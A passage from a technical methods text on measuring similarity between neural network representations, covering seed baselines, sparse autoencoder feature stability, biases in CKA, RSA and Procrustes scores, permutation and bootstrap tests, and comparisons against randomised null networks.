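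Some seed checks test only whether the relations between a network's layers are stable. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computed CKA between the layers of each network and compared the resulting maps across three seeds. The correlations between maps were above 0.99, which establishes that the relations between layers are stable. But two seeds could have identical maps and still represent the stimuli differently, because no score in a map compares one seed with another.

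### Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network

Tools for analysing a network also have random seeds. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers use the features to interpret what a network represents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same text in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. They paired the features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of the features were shared.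 For larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

The underlying network was the same every time, so these figures are ceilings for comparisons of different networks through their features. If the autoencoders of two language models shared 40% of their features by the same standard, they would overlap nearly as much as two autoencoders of a single model.

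Reusing a seed can also create agreement. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialized every autoencoder in their public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. Another group had matched features between adjacent layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run 75% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% because their dictionaries were half the size of those for Pythia and they compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

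The unstable features of different runs also covered nearly the same subspace of the activation space, but along different axes. CKA and Procrustes distance ignore the choice of axes, so high similarity on either measure can't support a claim that two networks have the same individual features.

### Why seeds differ

One reason is that the task leaves part of the representation undetermined. A linear network computes the same outputs after an invertible change to its hidden layer if the next layer undoes the change. Shi and colleagues prove which of these equivalent networks training will reach in the simple case of a linear autoencoder, which encodes an input x as Ex and reconstructs it as WEx.

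Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the quantity

C = EEᵀ − WᵀW

never changes. To see why, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product WE. Then E changes at the rate −WᵀG and W at the rate −GEᵀ. It follows that EEᵀ and WᵀW both change at the rate −(WᵀGEᵀ + EGᵀW), so their difference keeps its initial value.

An invented example with two hidden units makes the consequence visible. The two inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and each unit handles one of them. The unit multiplies its input by e, and the decoder multiplies the result by w. Perfect reconstruction requires ew = 1, and gradient flow keeps e² − w² at its initial value c. Together, these two conditions give

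e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2

The data do not appear in this formula. Suppose that in one run c is 1.5 for the first unit and −1.5 for the second, and that another run has the reverse. The first run ends with e² equal to 2 and 0.5, and the second with 0.5 and 2. With unlimited stimuli,

CKA = (2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / (2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.47

Both runs reconstruct every input perfectly. Each one stretches a different direction, and more training data wouldn't change that.

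Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes this freedom. For a given product ew, e² + w² is smallest when e and w are equal in size. Both runs then treat the two inputs alike, and their CKA is 1. In the general theorem, weight decay leaves only the freedom to rotate the hidden layer, and rotation does not change CKA. Very small initial weights have almost the same effect, because they make c nearly zero.

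Shi and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders and tested whether their CKA was within 0.01 of its maximum. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs met this standard at any finite amount of training data. With weight decay, agreement was reliable with 4,096 or more training examples.

The results for image classifiers only partly followed the theory. Shi and colleagues compared the coordinates from which the last linear layer computes its output. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, the distances between stimuli agreed within the preset tolerance in all 96 pairs. Contrary to their prediction, the sets of nearest neighbours also agreed in all 96 pairs without weight decay.

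Stretching is probably a minor cause in ordinary networks. It is a linear change, so the best linear map from one seed to another would undo it, but the best rotation would not. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of map between pairs of retrained networks and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

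| Two seeds of | Best reordering of units | Best rotation and rescaling | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Allowing any linear map instead of just a rotation reduces the error by only about 13% to 15%, so most of the mismatch has some other source. In theory, perfect training on unlimited data would determine the last hidden layer of a GPT-style model up to a linear map, so finite data and imperfect training are likely causes. The architecture also contributes to what seeds share. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found that even untrained seeds of one vision architecture shared 72% to 89% of their neighbours.

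The training runs in a seed baseline need the same weight decay, initialization scale and optimizer as the networks under comparison. A baseline from runs without weight decay could be too low for networks trained with it, which would make those networks look closer to their ceiling than they are.

### Ten networks, 45 pairs

Ten networks give 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them. If one run went badly, nine scores are low for the same reason. In the PolyPythias example, the two outliers among the ten largest runs affect 17 of the 45 pairs.

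A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the score of networks i and j be an overall mean plus one effect for each network, plus a remainder specific to the pair. The network effects have variance σ², the remainders have variance τ², and all of them are independent. With m networks, the variance of the average score over all pairs is

4σ²/m + 2τ²/(m(m − 1))

The first term shrinks as the number of networks grows, and the second shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If σ is 0.03, τ is 0.01 and there are ten networks, the standard error of the average is 0.019. Treating the 45 scores as independent would give 0.0065, about a third of the correct value.

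When differences between networks account for all the variation, the average over the 45 pairs of ten networks is only as precise as an average over five independent pairs. In general, an average over all pairs of m networks can be as imprecise as an average over m/2 independent pairs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for averages over all 91 pairs of 14 language models. These pairs could carry as little information as seven independent ones, so a valid bootstrap interval for such an average has to resample models rather than pairs.

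One way to handle the dependence is to use only disjoint pairs, as Shi and colleagues did in their training experiments, so that no run appears twice. This makes the pairs independent, but 48 pairs require 96 runs. Another option is to compute all the pairs and then leave out one network at a time to see how much the average changes. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) does this for ten seeds of each of its language models. One can also resample whole networks, as Sellam and colleagues do with the seeds of BERT.

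### Testing a difference by relabelling networks

Suppose a researcher trains several seeds on each of two datasets and wants to know whether the dataset affects the representation. If it has no effect, the labels "dataset 1" and "dataset 2" are arbitrary, and exchanging them between networks should make no systematic difference. This leads to a permutation test with networks in place of stimuli:

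1. Compute the similarity of every pair of networks, using the same layer and the same stimuli.
2. Subtract the average similarity between the groups from the average similarity within them.
3. Reassign the labels in every possible way that keeps the group sizes, and recompute the difference each time.
4. The p-value is the fraction of labellings, including the true one, whose difference is at least as large as the observed one.

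The similarities don't need to be recomputed, so the test takes almost no time once the networks are trained. The number of networks limits how small the p-value can be. Six networks can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, but swapping the labels doesn't change the difference, so there are only ten distinct results.

| Seeds per group | Distinct labellings | Smallest possible p-value |
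|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.00001 |

With three seeds per group, the test can't reach 0.05, however different the groups are. Using more stimuli doesn't help.

Shuffling the pairwise scores instead of the networks hides this limit. Two groups of three seeds give six scores within groups and nine between them. There are 5,005 ways to divide these 15 scores into sets of six and nine, so a test that shuffles the scores can give p = 0.0002 for the same six networks. That p-value is invalid because the scores are not exchangeable. For example, the three scores within one group come from only three networks, while three scores chosen at random usually involve more.

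Even five seeds per group can be too few when there are many groups. Parra's five kinds of text allow ten pairwise comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require p-values of at most 0.005. With five seeds per group, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, so no comparison could pass. Six seeds per group would make passing possible. A single test of all five groups doesn't have this problem, because there are more than five trillion ways to divide 25 networks into five groups of five. But a rejection would show only that the kind of text matters, not which groups differ.

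Relabelling also works for scores that each describe a single network. Parra tested how well each model's activations predict brain responses and compared five story models with three untrained ones. On two brain datasets, every story model beat every untrained model, the clearest result possible with these eight networks. There are 56 ways to label three of the eight as untrained, so the two-sided p-value was 2/56, or 0.036.

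Sometimes the groups use matching seeds, so each network in one group starts from the same initial weights as its counterpart in the other. Free relabelling would break up these pairs, so the valid test swaps labels only within each pair. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* describes such a test for differences between training objectives. Ten pairs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings, so the two-sided p-value can be as low as 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five pairs, the lowest possible value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the test needs at least six pairs to reach 0.05.

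## Confidence intervals from resampling stimuli and networks

Unlike a p-value, a confidence interval gives a range of similarity values consistent with the data. Researchers can use it to check whether a score reaches the seed baseline, or whether one pair of networks is more similar than another.

The spread of the shuffled scores can't be used for this interval, because it shows how scores vary for unrelated networks. With n stimuli, the standard deviation of debiased CKA for such networks is about √2/n. The score of two related networks also depends on which stimuli were sampled, and that part of the error usually shrinks only as 1/√n.

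A confidence interval accounts only for variation in what the researcher resamples, which can be the stimuli, the training seeds or both. Sometimes a study already includes every stimulus of interest, so there are no others to generalize to. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of finger movements that included all five fingers. Similarly, a comparison of two modular-addition networks on all 12,769 possible inputs has no uncertainty from the choice of stimuli.

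### Copies in a bootstrap sample

In an ordinary bootstrap over stimuli, each resample contains n draws with replacement from the n recorded stimuli, and the 95% percentile interval is the middle 95% of the resampled scores. This works well for an average, such as accuracy. But similarity scores compare stimuli with one another, and a resample contains only about 63% of the original stimuli, many of them more than once. Two copies of a stimulus are at distance zero in both networks, so the pair always counts as agreement between the networks.

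Resampling stimuli with replacement inflates neighbour overlap, because copies of a stimulus are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. For each stimulus drawn, the other n − 1 draws each have a 1/n chance of being the same stimulus, so there is about one copy on average. With k = 10, that copy fills one of the ten places and adds about 0.1 to the score. For two unrelated networks and 1,024 stimuli, the average overlap is 0.01 in the original data and about 0.11 in the resamples. The percentile interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.12 and excludes the correct value of 0.01.

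Using more stimuli doesn't reduce the error, because the average number of copies stays at one, but a larger k does, since one guaranteed match among 100 neighbours adds only 0.01. The error is also smaller for similar networks. With 10 neighbours, an overlap of 0.30 becomes 0.37 if the other nine places match as often as before.

In CKA, a copy acts like an additional diagonal entry. The resample has n true diagonal entries and about n more entries that pair a stimulus with its own copy, so the chance part of the numerator doubles. For two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of ν each, the average rises from about ν/n to

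resampled CKA ≈ 2ν / (n + ν)

Debiased CKA does worse under the bootstrap, which treats the recorded stimuli as if they were the whole population. The true value in that population is the ordinary CKA of the original data. Debiased CKA computed on resamples therefore averages close to that value, which includes the bias that debiasing removed.

RSA is the measure least affected by duplicate stimuli. In a resample of n stimuli, about one in n pairs consists of two copies of the same stimulus. The distance within these pairs is zero, so they share the lowest rank in both networks' lists of distances. This adds about 3/n to the rank correlation of unrelated networks, or 0.03 with 100 stimuli and 0.14 with 20. The effect can be large if RSA correlates the distances themselves instead of their ranks, because distances between different stimuli in a wide layer are nearly equal, which makes a distance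 of zero an extreme outlier.

The table applies these calculations to two unrelated layers of isotropic noise, with 1,024 units and 1,024 stimuli.

| Score | Average in the original data | Average in bootstrap resamples |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary CKA | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0.50 |
| RSA with ranks | 0 | 0.003 |
| RSA with squared Euclidean distances, without ranks | 0 | 0.33 |

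Centring the interval on the original score and using only the spread of the resamples removes most of the bias. However, the number of copies varies between resamples, which adds to the spread. For neighbour overlap between unrelated networks, the resamples have a standard deviation of about 0.0045, while the correct value is about 0.001.

### Intervals without copies

**Dropping copied pairs.** When Schütt and colleagues resample stimuli for RSA, they leave out every entry that compares a stimulus with a copy of itself, since any model would predict those distances correctly. For neighbour overlap, the equivalent is to ignore a stimulus's own copies when choosing its neighbours. Leaving out entries is awkward for debiased CKA, because Song and colleagues' formula assumes that only the diagonal is missing.

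**Subsampling** draws b different stimuli without replacement. The scores vary more than the full-sample score would, because each uses fewer stimuli, but they also vary less than scores from separate experiments would, because the subsamples overlap. Both effects together give

SE² = b / (n − b) × variance of the subsample scores

where SE is the standard error of the full-sample score. If b is half of n, the factor is 1, so the standard deviation over random halves is the standard error. The interval should be centred on the full-sample score, because using fewer stimuli raises the baselines of ordinary CKA and neighbour overlap. For neighbour overlap, halving k as well avoids this.

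**The jackknife** leaves out one stimulus at a time. If s₍ᵢ₎ is the score without stimulus i, and s̄ is the average of these n scores,

SE² = ((n − 1)/n) Σ (s₍ᵢ₎ − s̄)²

The jackknife leaves out one stimulus at a time, so no stimulus appears twice and debiased CKA stays debiased. It is a good default for scores that change smoothly with the data, as CKA does when the networks are clearly related. When stimuli are grouped, such as frames from ten films, the jackknife leaves out a whole film at a time, and n in its variance formula becomes the number of films.

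Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a score that is simpler to analyse. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) take three different stimuli and check, in each network, whether the first is closer to the second than to the third. Their triplet index is the share of triplets for which the result is the same in both networks. Apart from ties, unrelated networks score 1/2 on average, regardless of their width or the number of stimuli. Outliers also have limited influence, since corrupting the activations for 1% of the stimuli can change the index by at most about 0.03.

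Because the index averages terms that are either 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval without any resampling. With 1,024 independent stimuli, the index is within 0.074 of its population value with at least 95% probability. The interval has to hold for any two networks, so it is usually much wider than necessary. Soares and colleagues also bound the error from using a random selection of triplets to save time, but this bound does not include the error from sampling the stimuli. Using more triplets from the same 50 images does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 images.

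### Subjects and stimuli together

Schütt and colleagues consider experiments in which a computational model predicts the distances between stimuli in a brain region and is scored by its average agreement with several subjects' distance tables. Their two-factor bootstrap draws both subjects and stimuli with replacement, then takes the rows and columns for the drawn stimuli from each drawn subject's table.

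If someone repeated the experiment with new subjects and new stimuli, the variance of the score would have three parts:

σ²(both) ≈ σ²(subjects) + σ²(stimuli) + σ²(noise)

The noise term includes measurement noise and any tendency of particular subjects to respond unusually to particular stimuli. Resampling only subjects already picks up this noise, since it differs between subjects. Resampling only stimuli picks it up too. Resampling both at once therefore counts it three times:

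naive estimate ≈ σ²(subjects) + σ²(stimuli) + 3σ²(noise)

The correction combines three bootstraps so that the surplus cancels:

corrected estimate = 2 × (subjects-only estimate + stimuli-only estimate) − naive estimate

Suppose the true variance components are 4, 9 and 3, in units of 0.0001. The one-factor estimates are 7 and 12, and the naive two-factor estimate is 22. The correction gives 2 × (7 + 12) − 22 = 16, the sum of the true components, and the standard error falls from 0.047 to 0.040. Schütt and colleagues also keep the corrected estimate between the larger one-factor estimate and the naive one, which prevents a negative variance. With few subjects or stimuli, each term must also be multiplied by a factor such as N/(N − 1).

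They prefer an interval based on the t-distribution to one based on percentiles. If five subjects all have positive scores, every bootstrap average is positive too, so the percentile method rejects zero at any significance level. The t-interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. When they resample both factors, they set the degrees of freedom to the smaller sample size minus one.

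### How well the two-factor bootstrap performed

Schütt and colleagues first simulated two models that predicted different distances but performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli. Each simulated experiment used a smaller random sample of these stimuli, so one model could look better by chance. The false-positive rate of tests that accounted only for variation between subjects rose with the number of subjects, reaching 60% with 40 subjects. This happened because adding subjects made the average more precise for the sampled stimuli, which happened to favour one model. Tests that resampled stimuli kept the rate below 5%, and the naive two-factor version was extremely conservative.

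Next they simulated brain scans from the layers of AlexNet and tried to identify the layer behind each data set. They repeated each setting 100 times to measure the true variation in the scores. The corrected bootstrap estimated this variation accurately with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. Resampling stimuli overstated the variation when there were fewer of them, while resampling subjects understated it when there were very few. A wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in 0.3% of simulations.

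For real data, they drew small experiments from large ones and used the complete data as the truth. The functional MRI data came from five people who each saw 50 images 35 times. Five people are too few to resample, so this test covered only stimuli. The estimated standard deviation approached the true one as the number of stimuli rose. In calcium-imaging recordings from six visual areas of mice, the corrected two-factor estimate was accurate with 40 or more stimuli, while the naive one was much too large.

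These later tests check the standard errors rather than false positives, because no two AlexNet layers or brain areas fit the data equally well. The results also assume correlation-type scores between tables of distances. The closest equivalent for artificial networks is to compare one fixed network with several networks of another design, each trained from a different seed. By this standard, such a study should use about 20 seeds, and few use that many.

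### Can a similarity be negative?

An anonymous reviewer of Schütt and colleagues' paper questioned the test of a single model against zero. A t-test assumes that scores vary symmetrically around zero if the null hypothesis is true. The reviewer argued that the true similarity in a population should not be negative, so negative scores could come only from noise or the choice of stimuli. Decoding accuracy has a similar problem, since the true accuracy can't be below chance.

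Schütt and colleagues replied that a model's performance can be reliably negative. Reversing the sign of every entry in any table of distances, then adding a large enough constant, gives valid distances that correlate at −1 with the originals. They agreed that correlations tend to be positive in practice, because physically similar stimuli are similar in most representations.

The reply works for RSA but not for CKA. Debiased linear CKA can be negative in a sample, but the value it estimates, linear CKA with unlimited stimuli, can't be. Unrelated networks are therefore at the lower limit of the possible range. A symmetric interval describes the uncertainty there poorly, and a permutation test is a better way to test whether two networks are related at all.

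The reviewer also worried that such conservative tests would miss real differences. Schütt and colleagues attributed much of the conservatism to a simulation in which the two models performed equally on exactly the stimuli used, so the choice of stimuli added no variation for the bootstrap to detect.

### The Multi-Bootstrap over training seeds

Sellam and colleagues developed a similar method for machine learning, the Multi-Bootstrap. It resamples training seeds and test examples separately, both with replacement, and recomputes the average performance. If two versions of a model start from the same seeds, each resample uses the same seeds for both, so variation they share cancels. If the seeds are unrelated, the procedure draws them separately for each version but uses the same test examples for both. A published model with only one training run must be treated as fixed, so the interval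 accounts for seed variation only in the other model.

They demonstrated it on gender bias in BERT. The test measures how a system links pronouns to people in 60 occupations, and the bias score is the correlation between the system's gender skew for each occupation and US employment statistics. They compared 25 models trained from scratch on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns to 25 existing models briefly trained further on such text. Training from scratch lowered the bias score by 0.064 more than the brief additional training did.

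| What they resampled | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A study that accounted only for variation across seeds would have reported a clear effect. By contrast, the short additional training lowered the bias score by 0.162 relative to the original models (paired p = 0.001). Pairing each retrained model with its own starting point was useful because the original models' scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds.

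Schütt and colleagues' argument about triple counting applies to any experiment with two crossed factors. The Multi-Bootstrap doesn't correct for triple counting, so it can overstate the uncertainty if networks trained from different seeds do poorly on different examples. The excess becomes negligible with many seeds and many examples, which is the case Sellam and colleagues' proof covers, but it could matter with five seeds.

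Their proof also requires the metric to be an average over test examples, but they conjecture that the method works for any metric that behaves like an average in large samples. CKA and RSA generally behave this way when the networks are clearly related, but a metric that averages over pairs of stimuli still needs one of the remedies for copied stimuli.

Resampling networks with replacement can pair a network with itself, which raises the baseline. Suppose a researcher estimates a seed baseline from all pairs of ten networks, and the average score is 0.70. In a resample of ten networks, each pair has a 1/10 chance of being the same network twice, and such a pair scores 1. The resampled baseline is therefore 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73 on average. Leaving out these pairs removes the bias. The bias does not arise when every pair compares networks of two different designs, because the researcher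 then resamples the seeds of each design separately.

### Intervals for Procrustes distance and CKA

Chance alignment makes Procrustes distance too small, and bootstrap intervals don't reveal this bias. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, study this for the cosine shape similarity s/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖), where s is the sum of singular values from the earlier definition of Procrustes distance. They analyse two unrelated layers of d independent units. If d is large and there are many more stimuli than units, their result gives

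measured similarity ≈ 0.85 √(d/n)

With 100 units and 1,000 stimuli, the measured score is 0.27 when the true value is 0. Reducing it to 0.027 takes 100,000 stimuli. The score varies little around the wrong value, so a confidence interval based only on that variation can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

Pospisil and colleagues construct an estimate with a known limit on its bias. Computing s requires the square roots of the eigenvalues of a matrix. They approximate the square root by a polynomial, because each power of the eigenvalues, summed over all of them, has an unbiased estimate based on different stimuli. A polynomial that fits the square root closely has little bias but makes the estimate vary more, and the user chooses the compromise. The interval adds both sources of error:

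estimate ± (1.96 × standard error + largest possible bias)

In simulations, these 95% intervals missed the true value only 2.3% of the time, so they are somewhat wider than necessary.

These confidence intervals can be very wide. Pospisil and colleagues compared groups of 40 neurons within the visual cortex of the same mouse. With 400 images, the intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, the similarity was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75. The conventional estimate from 400 images was higher than theirs and did not reflect this uncertainty.

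Similarity is easier to estimate between artificial networks because they have no measurement noise and researchers can show them far more images. Pospisil and colleagues took 100 units from each of two ResNet-50 image classifiers and used 432,064 images to establish the true similarity. With the smallest samples, the conventional estimate was up to three times too high. The size of the error also depended on the units' effective dimension, so an apparent difference between pairs of networks could just reflect different amounts of bias.

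CKA has a similar limitation in principle. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator when both stimuli and units are random samples. They study a related distance that leaves out CKA's division. If ⟨K, L⟩ now stands for the average product of the two networks' centered inner products, with each table divided by the number of units, the distance is

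D² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

Each term can be estimated without bias using the same corrections that Chun and colleagues apply to CKA. But D² depends on the scale of the activations, so doubling one network's activations changes it.

The variance of this estimate is at most a constant times D²ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/d_X + 1/d_Y. With 1,000 stimuli and 100 recorded units per network, ε is 0.021. Increasing the stimuli to 10,000 lowers ε only to 0.020, while recording 200 units per network instead lowers it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of stimuli and units about equal. They found the predicted pattern in trained image networks and in recordings from two monkeys. Their advice applies to experiments that sample units, not to layers recorded in full.

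Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the standard error with a bootstrap over stimuli and units together. They warn that it becomes unreliable when D is at or near zero, meaning the two representations are nearly identical. The contributions of single stimuli, which normally dominate the variation, then vanish, and the bootstrap misestimates the variation that remains. The numerator of CKA has the same problem when the networks are unrelated. Shuffling stimuli solves the problem only for unrelated networks, because it tests for the absence of a relationship rather than for identity.

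### A difference between two pairs that share stimuli

Many claims compare two similarity scores, for example that a vision model is more similar to language model A than to B. Both scores come from the same stimuli, so they tend to be too high or too low together. *A low variance consistent test of relative dependency* (2014) accounts for this by deriving the joint distribution of two CKA numerators for large samples, then testing whether one is larger. *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016) gives a p-value based on the same joint distribution. A simpler alternative is to compute each numerator on a separate half of the data, which makes them independent, but each estimate then uses only half the stimuli. The numerators also depend on the scale of the activations, so a claim about CKA needs an interval for the difference between the normalized scores.

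For RSA, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* resamples the stimuli to compare two models when there are too few subjects, and warns that its basic bootstrap tests are "slightly optimistic". The jackknife is an alternative that also suits debiased CKA. In this invented example, the three models process the same 1,000 images and their captions. The vision model's debiased CKA is 0.460 with A and 0.430 with B. The researcher randomly divides the images into ten groups of 100, keeping near-duplicates together, and leaves out one group at a time.

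| Group left out | Vision and A | Vision and B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.434 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.456 | 0.425 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.462 | 0.434 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.453 | 0.424 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 0.434 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.459 | 0.431 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.463 | 0.433 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.452 | 0.425 | 0.027 |
| 9 | 0.464 | 0.432 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.428 | 0.032 |

The differences average 0.030, and their squared deviations from this average add up to 0.000032. With ten groups, the jackknife multiplies the sum by 9/10, so the standard error is √0.0000288 ≈ 0.0054. The t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 2.26, and the 95% interval is

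0.030 ± 2.26 × 0.0054, or 0.018 to 0.042

The same calculation for each column gives 0.428 to 0.492 for A and 0.404 to 0.456 for B. These intervals overlap, but the difference is clearly above zero. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval of −0.011 to 0.071 for the difference.

The interval from 0.018 to 0.042 applies to new images, but only to these three models. Suppose the researcher wants to compare the designs of A and B, and trains six seeds of each. The average difference is again 0.030 with the same standard error from the images, and each design's scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. The seeds then contribute a standard error of √(2 × 0.02²/6) ≈ 0.0115 to the difference. Adding the two variances gives a combined standard error of 0.0127, which is slightly conservative because both variances include the variation specific to each pairing of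 seed and image. With five degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.57 and the interval runs from −0.003 to 0.063. The researcher can claim that these copies of A are closer to the vision model than these copies of B, but needs more seeds to claim it for the designs.

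## Comparisons with untrained networks and networks of known origin

When two networks process the same photographs, part of their similarity comes from the photographs. Two pictures of one beach have nearly the same pixels, so almost any network, trained or not, will represent them similarly. A permutation test shuffles the stimuli, which destroys this agreement along with everything else the networks share, so it can't separate the agreement from what the networks learned. A stricter null hypothesis keeps the stimuli paired and replaces a trained network with an untrained or randomised one. The null baseline is the similarity that the stimuli and the architecture produce without training.

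### Two random maps of the same inputs

The simplest untrained network is a single layer of d linear units, each of which computes a randomly weighted sum of the m input values. Two such layers with independent weights both roughly preserve the distances between inputs, although neither has learned anything.

Han, Poggio and Cheung use this property in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) to shrink wide layers before further analysis. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, 6,862 random directions are enough to keep the squared distances among 3,000 images within 10% of their original values, however wide the layer was. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of images, so 6,000 images would need about 600 more.

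Preserved distances don't guarantee a high similarity score, because the distances may hardly differ in the first place. Suppose the m input values are independent and normal with equal variance. The squared distances between inputs then vary around their mean with a relative variance of about 2/m. Each random layer adds its own error, with a relative variance of about 2/d. The correlation between the two layers' squared distances is the share of variance they have in common:

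(2/m) / (2/m + 2/d) = d / (m + d)

Linear CKA with unlimited stimuli has the same value, d/(m + d). The squares of the d² covariances between units of different layers average m, so they sum to d²m. Within one layer, the squared variances of the d units add about dm² to that sum. Linear CKA is therefore about d²m/(dm² + d²m), which simplifies to d/(m + d).

| Units per layer, with 1,000 input dimensions | CKA between two unrelated random layers |
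|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |

Unlike the chance inflation of ordinary CKA, this similarity is real. It remains with unlimited stimuli, so neither debiasing nor calibration removes it.

Real inputs don't vary equally in all directions. With unequal variances, the same calculation gives a CKA of about d/(ν + d + 1), where ν, the effective dimension of the inputs, replaces m. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so ν is far smaller than the number of pixels. With an effective dimension of 10, two random layers of only 64 units would have a CKA of about 0.85.

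### Why one simulation found no similarity

We can use this formula to check the simulation described earlier, in which Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs. For linear maps with d units and m input dimensions, the calibrated score should be close to d/(m + d). With 2,048 units, the largest width in their main simulations, it should be 0.67 for 1,024 input dimensions and 0.17 for 10,000. A score below 0.01 would require more than 200,000 input dimensions.

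The simulation's description omits the input dimension, but it was probably very large. Independent Gaussian inputs also have the highest effective dimension possible for their size, which makes the shared geometry as weak as possible. So the result probably doesn't apply to photographs or sentences.

Real images can produce the opposite result. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two randomised copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 by adding different random noise to every weight. In the first layer, the two copies had a CKA of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 images, while the original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95. Chance may have inflated both scores, because the demonstration used just 20 images. The result still fits the finding mentioned earlier that untrained networks with the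 same vision architecture but different seeds shared most of their neighbours.

### Families of null networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns comparisons with randomised networks into a general test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of locations tested, found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper collects similar failures in AI research, where methods for explaining networks return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

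Applied to a similarity score, the test works as follows.

1. Choose a way to generate null networks, such as redrawing all the weights.
2. Compute a test statistic for the trained network. This could be its CKA with another network, or its highest CKA in a layer grid.
3. Generate a set of null networks and repeat the entire analysis with each of them, on the same stimuli.
4. Calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with null networks in place of shuffles.

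Twenty null networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048. Redrawing weights requires no training, so this is much cheaper than a seed baseline.

The conclusion depends on what the null networks keep.

| Null network | What it keeps | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | The architecture and the stimuli | Training contributed to the similarity |
| Some blocks redrawn | Everything the other blocks learned | Training of the redrawn blocks contributed |
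| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between stimuli | The result depends on individual units |
| Early checkpoint of training | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training contributed |

Random rotations are useless as a null baseline for CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance or neighbour overlap, because rotating a representation leaves these scores unchanged. Every null network would get the same score as the trained one, so p would be 1. Rotations make sense only for scores that match individual units. Early checkpoints from the same run are not independent networks, so a valid p-value needs separate runs.

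*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the test on probes rather than similarity scores. A probe is a simple model that predicts some property from a layer's activations. In each of three experiments, the researchers compared a trained language model with 100 randomised versions of it.

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the same layer in the randomised networks.
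- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks. Much of this information is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent single words or word pieces at the input, and some of it survives random layers.
- **Locations of places.** The researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the blocks after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After the last random block, a probe could still explain about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that.

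The third experiment shows why partial randomisation is useful for comparing language models. Two models may be similar because their embeddings put related words close together, even if their later layers have little in common. Redrawing every weight would randomise the embeddings too, so the test could reject the null because of the embeddings alone. Keeping the trained embeddings and redrawing only the other weights makes the comparison a test of the later layers.

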